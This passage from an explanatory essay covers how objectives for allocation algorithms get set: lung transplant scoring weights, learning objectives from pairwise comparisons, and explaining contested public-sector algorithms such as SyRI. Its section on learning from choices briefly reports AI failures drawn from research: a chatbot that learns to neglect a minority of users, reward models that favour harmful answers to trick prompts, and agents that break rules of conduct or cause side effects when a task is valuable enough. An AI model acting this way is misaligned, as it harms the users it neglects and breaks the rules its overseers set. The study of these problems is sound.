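| Placement efficiency (closeness to the donor) | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The committee's printed figures add up to only 91%. Its weight for biology was probably 19%, not the printed 10%, because Alcorn also gives the committee's total for equity as 54%, which is the sum of 19% for biology, 26% for children and 9% for past donors. In the old rules for adult donors, the 4% for age favoured adults.

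The figures for the old rules come from a different method. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the weights that best reproduced past rankings. They fitted a formula to the order of patients on 6,466 lists for adult donors from 2018, each with about 400 patients. In the formula, 25 points on the old 100-point scale of medical priority counted as much as being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor. The formula reproduced the old rankings well but removed the sudden drop at 250 miles. For example, a patient with a priority of 90 at 251 miles scores 2.85 and one with a priority of 50 at 200 miles scores 1.61, so the sicker patient now comes first.

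The 81% weight for distance is misleading, as Alcorn warned. It compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which is probably too far for a lung to travel. With the farthest patient at 1,000 miles, the same formula would have given distance a weight of about 48%. The inferred weights also describe a rule, including its arbitrary circles, rather than what anybody thought was fair.

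### What the public exercises measured

In the 2020 exercise, 196 people compared the components in pairs. Of these, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included recipients' relatives. Participants took eight minutes on average. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

Moderate averages often hid strong disagreement. When people compared urgency with survival after a transplant, both patients and hospital professionals gave extreme answers in each direction, and the averages leaned only slightly one way. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and arrange offers, gave past donors the highest priority, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

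One participant objected to the comparison itself, writing that what mattered was how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, and that "this shouldn't be framed as an either-or". That is an argument for ranking people by treatment effect. Participants who are asked to weight two separate goals can make that argument only in the comments box.

A similar exercise for kidneys followed in early 2022. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports that the 431 participants gave the highest priority to patients who could no longer have dialysis and the lowest to patients near the donor. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers reworded the description of a nearby patient to tell participants to assume that the other patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anybody who had already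 answered may have imagined a much shorter journey.

The kidney exercise also shows how much the weighting of groups matters. Hospital professionals made up 65% of participants, patients 10% and the general public 1%, so a simple average mostly reflects the professionals' views. Larkin also reports results that weight six groups equally, which gives about four members of the public as much say as about 280 hospital professionals. Neither calculation is neutral, and so few participants came from outside the hospitals that neither can show what the wider public wants.

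### Choosing the final lung weights

The lung committee asked for simulations of how different weights would affect the patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019, rather than simply adopting the public's answers. In the simulation of the old rules, 435 people died on the list over the two years, and half of all lungs travelled more than 195 nautical miles.

| Weight on distance | Deaths if urgency and later survival count equally | Deaths if urgency counts double | Median distance with equal weights |
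|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 | 353 miles |
| 15% | 269 | 236 | 283 miles |
| 20% | 280 | 247 | 236 miles |

Every version greatly reduced deaths, so the case for replacing the circles did not depend on the exact weights, but choosing among the versions involved a judgement about values. The committee gave distance 10% of the weight and weighted urgency and later survival equally. Doubling the weight on urgency would have meant 29 fewer deaths on the list, but with equal weights more lungs went to people likely to live for a long time afterwards.

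In its own answers in 2020, the committee rated urgency nearly three times as highly as later survival, whereas participants in the public exercise rated the two about equally. The final weights match the public's ratio. Public participation may therefore have changed the result, although Valapour and colleagues attribute the committee's choice to the simulations.

### Results since 2023

The lung transplant rate rose by 16% in the first year of continuous distribution, from 281 to 327 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. Removals from the list of patients who had died or become too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years.

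Later figures are more mixed. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that deaths among adults waiting rose from 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest the rise may be a temporary effect of giving the sickest patients transplants so quickly. The share of transplants involving a distance of 500 miles or more has also grown, from under 15% before the change to over half now.

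The new score also disadvantaged some patients by accident. People with blood type O can take lungs only from type O donors, and their transplant rate fell after the launch. The network adjusted the score in September 2023, but type O patients still had the lowest transplant rate of any blood type in 2024. After the adjustment, about 14.5% of type O lungs still went to patients with other blood types, according to committee minutes from OPTN (2025).

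Not all of the improvement is due to the new weights. The transplant rate has more than tripled since 2013, and most of that rise came before the score existed. The supply of donors has also grown. The fall in deaths is in line with the simulations, but no patients stayed under the old rules as a comparison group.

### The fight over five percentage points

The score determines who should get the first offer, but procurement organisations sometimes skip down the list, often to place an organ quickly. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, by Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), links this practice to medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that skipping had increased with the introduction of the lung score. The board asked the lung committee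 for a remedy, and the main proposal was to weight closeness to the donor more heavily.

According to minutes published by OPTN (2025), the committee knew when it met on 17 November that raising the weight from 10% to 15%, with a scale that gave far fewer points beyond 400 nautical miles, would shorten the median journey by about 100 miles and reduce the number of hospitals among the first 25 offers from 16 to 14. It also knew that deaths on the waiting list rose slightly in the simulation, within its margin of error, and that short patients and children did slightly worse.

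HRSA's representatives argued that about 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024, that compliance had fallen most where the new score had changed most, and that the network now faced legal liability. They wanted to make the change, watch the results for about two months and adjust the policy if necessary.

Committee members replied that skipping was already declining and doubted that distance was the cause. Each hospital has an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for every patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours even if all the hospitals were close together. A representative of the national transplant registry added that deaths on the list are too rare for a small increase to show up quickly.

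All 12 recorded votes were for no change until the committee had seen more data. The committee then voted on what the board should do if it insisted on acting. Nine members chose the 15% option and three abstained. The committee opposed the change unanimously, as critics later wrote, but most of its members also named the 15% option as the least bad of the three.

Three days later the board approved the increase by 30 votes to 2. Its minutes record the urgency of the problem and a worry that compliance had improved only because people knew they were being watched (OPTN, 2025). The board used an emergency procedure that allows a change to take effect before public comment. In February 2026 the network's executive committee described the decision as a response to an HRSA directive on "allocation inequities" (OPTN, 2026).

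The increase affects the trade-offs more than its size suggests. Distance used to have 10 points against 90 for everything else, and it now has 15 against 85. Suppose a nearby patient gets all the points for distance and a faraway patient gets a quarter of them. The faraway patient used to need a lead of 7.5 points on the other components to rank first. With those components still scored out of 90, that patient now needs a lead of 11.9 points, which is 59% more. The board cut each of the other components by the same proportion, so their weights relative to one another did not change.

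### Patients' objections and the comment period

On 24 February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and the network with the support of 17 patient groups. The foundation asked when the public could comment, when the change would start and why the board had overridden its experts. It also objected that the board was taking points from biological factors such as blood type and short stature. The board took more from urgency and later survival (1.4 points each) than from biology (0.8 points), but the groups had reason to worry because short patients had done worse in the simulations.

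The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation drafted a letter that many people sent, and told supporters they could submit it "in less than 60 seconds" (*Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation*, 2026). The number of identical letters is a poor measure of what most patients want, but several other comments added evidence or arguments.

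In comments collected by OPTN, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington cited a new analysis in which the change reduced access to donors in every region and more than doubled the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals. The director of a tissue-typing laboratory saw no modelling of patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, accepted the board's right to decide but asked why it had departed from the committee's advice.

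One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, criticised the new weights in May but changed sides in June. He wrote that expert committees can talk themselves into poor decisions, and that giving distance more weight might reduce the incentive to keep patients on the list in an extremely sick state. He accepted that deaths on the list might rise for a time.

The change expires after 12 months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. Asking people again how much they value efficiency would not settle whether to keep the change. Participants ranked efficiency last in 2020, presumably because they thought of it as saving time and money, whereas HRSA wants it as a way to get hospitals and procurement organisations to follow the list. If 15% of lungs bypass the list, the published weights do not decide who gets those lungs. Somebody who cares only about the sickest patients could therefore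 support more weight on distance if it stopped the skipping. Whether it would depends on what causes the skipping, and the committee had good reasons for doubt.

The dispute affects other organs too. The kidney score never came into use because the network had paused work on scores for other organs by November 2025. That month, the board discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting that work. Meanwhile, the network was drafting a separate fast route for placing kidneys, which suggests that getting people to follow the existing lists had become more urgent than agreeing on new weights.

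### Who should set them

The lung committee was better qualified than anyone else to judge whether shorter distances would stop procurement organisations from skipping patients, but not to decide whether a child should come before an adult. Experts who set weights answer both kinds of question at once, and they can easily present a value judgement as a factual one.

Asking the public gives a say to people who live with the results, and the lung exercise may have helped shift the balance between urgency and later survival. But its participants volunteered, spent eight minutes on it and compared abstract goals before seeing any simulation. Boston parents had also approved of later high school starts before they saw what that meant for their own children. An exercise that showed people the likely deaths, distances and transplant rates under each set of weights would take longer but produce more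 useful answers.

Elected politicians have the clearest right to choose between goals, because voters can remove them. That control is weak, since hardly anyone votes based on lung allocation. HRSA answers to an elected government, yet the patient groups were still asking for an explanation three months after the vote. Political accountability works better for a few large choices, such as whether children get priority, than for raising a weight from 10% to 15%.

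In a negotiation, the affected groups bargain over the weights until each can accept the result. They can make trades that a survey would miss. For example, the committee might have accepted more weight on distance in return for extra points for short patients. A board representative said the network could pursue those extra points separately. The groups may reach an agreement at the expense of people who are not represented, such as patients who are not yet ill. If the negotiation fails, the old weights stay in place, which favours whoever benefits from them.

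An agency can divide the work among these groups. Experts can estimate what each set of weights would do, a broad group of people can say which results they prefer, and an accountable body can decide and publish its reasons, especially when it rejects advice. For the flats, the council should do this with invented applicants and settle both the weights and the method of averaging before it opens the real list. Otherwise a councillor who knows F or A can argue for whichever method gives a flat to the applicant they prefer.

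## Learning the objective from choices instead of writing it down

People who cannot put a number on danger or delay can usually say which of two applicants they would house. An analyst can collect many such comparisons, or use officials' past decisions, and search for an objective function that would produce the same choices. Researchers recovered the weights in the old lung rules this way, and AI companies use a similar method to train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers.

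Much of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a hidden score u. A person choosing between A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = eᵘ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᴮ⁾)

A wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 95% of the time if its score is three points higher. A computer adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. If the scores come from a formula, such as a weight for danger plus a weight for nights in shelter, the computer adjusts the weights instead and can then score applicants whom nobody has compared.

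Several objectives can fit the same choices. Suppose a council's programme of rent support and home visits has always given places to people leaving hospital before people staying with relatives. By the council's figures, 100 places prevent 25 cases of homelessness in the first group and 2 in the second. This order is consistent with weighting every case equally, favouring hospital leavers, or even giving cases among people staying with relatives ten times the weight, since 2 × 10 is still less than 25.

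More decisions of the same kind would not show which objective the council had. The objective would matter if the council then considered a mediation service that prevented 10 cases per 100 places in either group. Depending on the objective, the council should be indifferent between the groups, put hospital leavers first or put people staying with relatives first.

### What a Mexican poverty programme valued

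Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, narrow the possibilities by first estimating how much each household gains from a policy. They then assume that the policy ranks household i by

wᵢ × (b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + b₃Δ₃ᵢ + a)

Each Δ is the effect of help on one outcome, and each b is the value the policy places on that outcome. The term a is the value of giving help regardless of its measured effects, and wᵢ is a welfare weight that depends on characteristics such as income. A computer finds the w, b and a that best reproduce the policy's ranking.

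The method needs characteristics that change how much a household gains but not how much officials want to favour it. Without them, favouritism alone could explain any ranking of households. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, assuming that officials did not particularly want to favour households on that basis.

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also chose 320 villages at random to join in 1998 and made 186 others wait until 2000, which let researchers measure the effects.

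The table compares the ranking of 7,767 households with the welfare weights it implies. It also shows the weights implied by a revised 2003 score and those that Mexican residents stated in a 2023 survey. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no preference and a positive number means the characteristic raises a household's priority.

| Characteristic | Original ranking | Weight implied by original score | Weight implied by 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
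|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Higher income | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked well above others similar in income, size, age and education. They also gained much more from the grants, which more than accounts for their higher rank. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same researchers, points out that critics who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would be missing this. It suggests that local groups could run these "value audits" on a proposed policy, such as a vaccine distribution plan, and take the results to a public hearing.

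The negative weight on indigenous households depends on measuring gains in consumption in proportion to what a household already consumes, as the main analysis does. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every extra peso equally, the weight became positive, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking suggests. The safer conclusion is that the ranking exaggerated any preference for indigenous households.

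As with the lung rules, the weights describe the rule, not what officials intended. The officials built the score to predict which households were poor, and may not have known who would gain most. An audit is still useful because it shows them the consequences of their rule. They can also run the method in reverse by stating their values and seeing which ranking follows. For example, a government that cared only about school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first.

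### When the people compared disagree

PROGRESA had a single official ranking, but a council that surveys residents gets many conflicting answers. Suppose the council is building two-storey flats and can afford balconies, larger kitchens or a lift. It asks 100 future tenants to compare the options in pairs. The first two rows of this invented example show how much each option is worth to a tenant. The council cannot see these values.

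| | Balconies | Larger kitchens | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of 80 tenants who can climb stairs | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Value to each of 20 wheelchair users | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Average value | 8.2 | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Score from the Bradley–Terry model | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

The lift gets the lowest score even though its average value is by far the highest, because a wheelchair user who cannot reach an upstairs flat gives one answer per comparison, just like a neighbour who would quite like a balcony. If the wheelchair users had valued the lift at 7 instead of 100, everybody would have given the same answers, but the lift's average value would have been the lowest of the three.

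In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method can always rank options correctly by their average value from comparisons like these, however many people answer. In their example, a chatbot advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which badly hurts the few users who need them.

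They also show that the standard method instead ranks the options as a Borda count would, the voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. At the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual share. In the example, the model predicts that balconies beat kitchens 72.5% of the time and the lift 87.4% of the time, which averages 80%. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores must rank the options by their actual shares, which is the Borda order.

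The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every option, and neither holds for real models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also see an advantage in the rule, because a Borda count rewards broadly acceptable options and marks down divisive ones, though critics complain that it favours bland ones.

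*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of their pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda count picks red, although three of the five people put blue first. Red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But, as when G joined the council's list, the result depends on which options are included. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two.

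Developers often reduce each pair to its majority answer before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win. This would select blue and still rank the lift last. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a 2026 method by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweights the comparisons so that the scores respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. This method would not help the wheelchair users either, because they are in the minority in every comparison involving the lift.

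Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which criterion each person had used. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range instead reduced this to 13%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only two percentage points.

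A wide range shows that people disagree, but not who should prevail. The council could learn more by asking richer questions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden groups with different preferences, and that people have to rank at least three options. The council could also ask who uses a wheelchair, and then require step-free access as a constraint without waiting for a model to detect the need.

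Asking people how strongly they feel, as Saaty's 1-to-9 scale does, invites exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and note that a Borda count already gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, someone who wants balconies can help them win by ranking the closest rival last.

### Staying uncertain and asking

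A system can also keep several possible objectives and give each a probability. Suppose it gives the nurse's and the treasurer's weights for the three flats a 50% chance each of being right. D and I get flats under both sets of weights. F has the highest average score for the third flat, about 42. If the system first asked which weights were right, it would choose B (59) under the nurse's or C (51) under the treasurer's, for an average of 55. Asking therefore raises the expected score by about 13 points, so a system designed this way has a reason to accept correction.

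This calculation assumes that somebody knows the answer. A system that is uncertain about what one person wants can ask that person. But the nurse and the treasurer both know what they want, and they disagree, so whether the flat goes to B or C depends on which of them the system asks.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should never become completely certain of their objective. He relies less on Arrow's theorem, some of whose conditions may not bind an AI system, than on results from population ethics, the study of how to compare groups of different sizes. One of these starts with a small, very happy population:

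1. Make everyone slightly happier and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This should not make things worse, since nobody loses.
2. Share the happiness out equally, so that everyone's life is only just worth living. If enough people were added, this should not make things worse either.
3. Make everyone in this huge population slightly happier, which is an improvement.
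4. Compare the result with the original population. Most people think that a small, very happy population is at least as good as a huge one whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the huge population is better, which contradicts the fourth. Any objective function that ranks all these populations must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley points out that learning the objective from people does not avoid this, because their answers contain the same conflict.

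He suggests letting the system leave some pairs unranked. It has to leave at least two pairs in the cycle unranked, because if it left only one, the rankings of the others would determine it. Alternatively, the system can give each comparison a probability. In a cycle of n steps, at least one principle then has at least a 1/n chance of being broken.

For example, majorities in the council's earlier vote preferred F to A, A to E and E to F. If the system treats the three voters' rankings as equally likely, each of these preferences has a one-third chance of being wrong. No other probabilities could bring all three chances below a third, because any ranking of F, A and E contradicts at least one of the preferences.

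Eckersley suggests that a system act only if one option is more likely to be best than the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. F, A and E are equally likely to be best, so the system would return the decision to the council. He admits that the main difficulty with his proposal is knowing what to do in such cases. Doing nothing would leave a flat empty, so a lottery among the three would probably be better.

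The argument from population ethics has limited force for housing, because all ten applicants already exist. Eckersley expects other conflicting goals to cause similar trouble, and impossibility results about fairness partly support him. A weighted sum still ranks the applicants consistently, but the ranking may include decisions that nearly everyone on the council thinks are wrong.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, also distrust fixed weights but are more hopeful about learning. In their model, an AI agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from rewards in each situation ends up choosing each action as often as people reward it, so it chooses the task 80% of the time if that is how often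 they reward it.

Brennan and colleagues tested the idea only on small neural networks, and they accept that networks trained in a badly designed environment learn bad trade-offs just as effectively. If the council used this method, the dispute over weights would become a dispute over whose approval counts as a reward.

### Gaps that more choices cannot fill

People often work together without agreeing on every goal in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an objective function to an employment contract. Both leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation, writing everything down takes too much work, or some goals are too hard to measure. Contract drafters may also leave gaps on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more.

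Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and the contract does not mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it because courts, customs, reputation and guilt supply an unwritten term against breaking things. A robot whose formula rewards only moving boxes has no such term and knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to draw on outside rules and institutions too, because no one can add every local norm to the formula, just as no one can write a complete contract.

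The comparison gives an agency a reason to decide, before it starts using an algorithm, who will handle cases the formula's designers did not foresee and when to review the formula. It also supports putting less weight on what is easy to measure. Economists have shown that employers may do better to weaken a bonus for measurable work if it draws effort away from work they cannot measure. A council might therefore give shelter nights less weight than their importance suggests if the formula has no good measure of danger.

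Outside rules help less when people dispute them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold urgently needed medical supplies and that the patients consider the vase sacred, believing that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The worker then can't rely on common sense to decide what to do.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is a standard that the system has yet to learn, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. A learning system may confuse the two, but more comparisons can help to tell them apart. If the nurse's and the treasurer's answers move closer together as they learn about more cases, part of their dispute was uncertainty. If their answers become steadier but stay opposed, further questions will only measure the disagreement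 more precisely.

Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Its options are "on a par", which means that they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they are not equal. A slight worsening of B's health would settle whether B or C gets a flat if their claims were exactly equal, but not if they were on a par. Somebody has to commit to one kind of claim. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to make such commitments openly to the people affected, and to treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need to change. They recognise that these people differ in power, so an open process can still favour whoever is best organised.

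In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) divides specifying an objective into three problems. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action's consequences will be. The dynamic problem is that the target changes over time, sometimes because of the system itself.

Choices are evidence of what people want, though Großmann stresses that this evidence is incomplete. Choices also cannot settle the normative problem. A Borda count is one answer to that problem, and a developer can adopt it without realising. Learning from choices can also hide the dynamic problem. If a council has housed people by waiting time for ten years, residents may come to regard waiting as the fair test, and a model trained on their comparisons would seem to confirm that the rule was right.

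Großmann discusses two replies from 2025. Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that useful systems can work this way, but notes that somebody must keep making value judgements to run them. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles produced by a fair process, instead of looking for one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

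Moving the problem can still help, because people who disagree with a result may accept the process that produced it, as LifeLink of Florida did in the lung dispute. The patient groups also objected to the process, and records of past lung allocations could not have shown whether they were right.

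## Explaining decisions to people who dispute the goal

Suppose the council ranks its ten applicants by how many nights each is likely to spend in shelters over the next year, and gives the three flats to A, E and I. B, who sleeps rough and has heart failure, asks why he did not get one. The council could tell him how the model reached its prediction, why the council chose to count shelter nights, or who made that choice and how. Each of these explanations addresses a different complaint.

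### Three letters to one refused applicant

A letter about the model's output might read:

> The model predicted that you would spend 10 nights in shelters over the next year. The applicants who got flats had predictions of 310, 240 and 220 nights. Yours was low mainly because shelters have few records of you staying there. You would have got a flat if your prediction had been above 220 nights.

A letter about the objective would need to cover the alternatives too:

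> We wanted to house the people who would otherwise spend longest without a home. We counted shelter nights because we have records of them, although we know they leave out nights on the street. We also considered ranking people by their risk of dying, which would have given you a flat. We decided against it because the three people on that list would probably spend 150 nights in shelters between them, compared with 770 for the people we housed. We accepted that the people we housed were less likely to die than those three.

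A letter about the process would describe how the council settled on that objective:

> The housing committee chose this measure in March by five votes to four, after a public hearing. A hospital nurse argued for ranking people by danger, and her reasons are in the minutes. Nobody who sleeps rough spoke at the hearing. The committee will vote again next March, and you can speak to it before then.

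| B's objection | Letter that deals with it | What B can do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I spent 60 nights in a shelter under another name" | Output | Have the record corrected and ask for a new prediction |
| "I have no home on any night, but you only count nights indoors" | Objective | Argue for a measure that includes the street |
| "I am more likely to die than A" | Objective | Dispute the council's reasons, now that he knows them |
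| "Nobody like me had a say" | Process | Quote the letter, which confirms it, and speak before the next vote |
| "You should have rented more flats" | None | Ask who set the budget |

Most research on explainable AI concerns a system's output. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives the example of Nora, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm. The usual methods identify which of her characteristics mattered, or compare her with a similar candidate who got the job. Kasirzadeh argues that the system's design, including its training data, how it represents applicants and the function it optimises, also explains the rejection, because a different design could have produced a different result.

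B's case supports this. If the council had used the model to predict deaths, he would have come first. He needs to know that the model predicts shelter nights, but he also needs the council's reasons for choosing that target, which no analysis of the model can supply.

### Seven obstacles to explanation

De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), of Delft University of Technology, doubt that explanations will win over people who dispute the goal. In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, they describe seven challenges that explainable AI faces in government. The table applies each challenge to the flats.

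| Challenge | How it might arise with the flats |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | B cannot judge whether the model treated him fairly |
| Contested explanations | An analyst decides which of the model's many inputs to mention |
| Changing data and decisions | The council retrains the model in spring, and January's letter is out of date |
| Interacting algorithms | The prediction relies on another program that matches records from several agencies |
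| Dependence on context | The reason for B's refusal does not explain C's |
| Wicked problems | "Need" has several defensible meanings, and the model uses one |
| Unused causality | The letter gives a sensible cause that the model did not rely on |

The last challenge is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. B's letter says that his prediction was low because shelters have few records of him, but it may have depended mostly on his age. De Bruijn and colleagues point out that only regular audits can show whether an explanation matches the system in use.

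Explaining decisions one at a time can leave out a pattern that people object to. Britain used an algorithm to decide which visa applications needed more scrutiny. Officials might have been able to justify how they handled any single application, but critics feared that the algorithm gave white applicants faster treatment, a pattern nobody could see from one case.

De Bruijn and colleagues put most weight on wickedness. Wicked problems are ambiguous, they argue, and "it is impossible to explain something ambiguous". They also expect the reception of an explanation to depend on how much political conflict surrounds the decision and how much it affects people:

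| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Little political conflict | Few people want an explanation, and simple rules may do | People accept most decisions, but those who lose have a reason to make the issue political |
| Much political conflict | People suspect even small decisions, which come to seem important | People distrust the explanation, however good it is |

The paper's three cases all ended up in the corner with high conflict and high impact. They are the British visa system, risk scores for American defendants, and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. For cases like these, de Bruijn and colleagues suggest seven strategies, which agencies should combine:

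- Explain the decision as a whole. A judge has to justify a verdict whatever the risk score was.
- Negotiate the algorithm with the people it affects, including what it may decide and which variables it uses.
- Explain the process of designing it, including who took part and how they handled disagreement.
- Build institutions, such as regulators and review committees, that can challenge it.
- Use competing algorithms trained on separately collected data, and let a person decide when they disagree.
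- Design the algorithm around stated values, and test it for discrimination.
- Have professionals judge the same cases without the algorithm and compare the results.

De Bruijn and colleagues had not tested any of these strategies in practice, and warn that they take time and money and may fail.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records from tax, benefits and other agencies and flagged people for investigation. De Bruijn and colleagues write that officials could have at least partly explained how it worked, but that society rejected it because it could put anybody under suspicion. Their account differs from the court judgment that ended its use.

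The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted the law's goal, agreeing that fraud was costing the state hundreds of millions of euros and that the government had a pressing need to act.

The court's objections to SyRI concerned secrecy and oversight. The government called SyRI's method a simple decision tree. Each warning sign earned points, with more points for less likely signs, and a total above a cut-off could lead to a report on the person. But the government would not disclose the warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid them. The court therefore could not check whether that description was correct, whether the signs indicated fraud, or whether SyRI treated poverty or an immigrant background as suspicious.

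The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, though a report could stay on a register for two years. The court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves. It also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data, when the 17 permitted categories covered almost every kind of personal information.

SyRI is weak evidence that good explanations fail, because the government never offered one. The ruling also left room for risk profiles under a law that revealed the warning signs or made up for their secrecy with other safeguards.

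Full disclosure would not have answered every objection, however. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had told the court that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular. Someone who asks why the government never searched wealthy districts needs its reasons for choosing where to look, which a list of warning signs would not include.

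Another Dutch case shows how little explaining a model's output can achieve alone. Rotterdam had its own model for choosing which welfare recipients to re-examine. It used 315 facts about each person and led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The city dropped it in 2021. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, identified five hazards in the way the city used the model. Even assuming that explanation tools worked as well as anyone could hope, they judged that the tools could reduce only two: staff misunderstanding the scores, and recipients struggling to make complaints.

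The tools would not have fixed biased data, stopped the city from repeatedly investigating the same innocent people, or helped people whom the city never told that a model had selected them. When Buszydlik and colleagues used one method to calculate what a person would have to change to get a different result, some answers involved as many as 70 facts. They worked from documents about a single system, so two out of five is not a general success rate. But their findings support de Bruijn and colleagues' advice to explain the whole process.

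### Whether ambiguity rules out an explanation

In their claim about ambiguity, De Bruijn and colleagues confuse explaining a problem with explaining a decision. Nobody can give a single correct account of why people in the town are homeless, but the council can still give a true account of why it refused B. It chose one measure in a recorded vote, for reasons it can state. Courts also choose one reading and explain why whenever they apply a vague law, and a judge who disagrees can write a dissent.

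Ambiguity does prevent an agency from proving that its decision was the only right one. If the agency promises such proof, it will lose the argument as soon as somebody proposes another reasonable objective. De Bruijn and colleagues advise agencies to explain their decisions and processes, which assumes that agencies can give a more modest explanation, so their strategies are sounder than the claim that precedes them.

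The advice to negotiate algorithms has a different weakness. De Bruijn and colleagues say the parties must reach a consensus, but they define wicked problems partly by the lack of consensus on values. If the nurse thinks danger should come first and the treasurer thinks cost should, negotiation may persuade neither of them.

Shen and colleagues set a more realistic aim, drawing on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that deep differences have a proper place in democracy. They suggest asking people not to vote but to write a policy proposal together that shows they understand each other's views. Researchers could then test whether the discussion had changed anyone's decisions. The nurse and the treasurer might at least agree on which records to use, how appeals should work and when to review the measure. The letter to B could report what they agreed on and where they still differed.

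### When competing algorithms agree

De Bruijn and colleagues suggest that a decision is more likely to be correct if algorithms trained on separate data all reach it, though they admit that all the algorithms could be wrong. The test works only if the algorithms optimise for the right goal. Suppose three firms each build a model for the council from their own data, and the models predict that B will spend 8, 10 and 14 nights in shelters. The council would refuse him a flat whichever model it used. The models' agreement is good evidence for a prediction B never disputed, that he will spend few nights in shelters.

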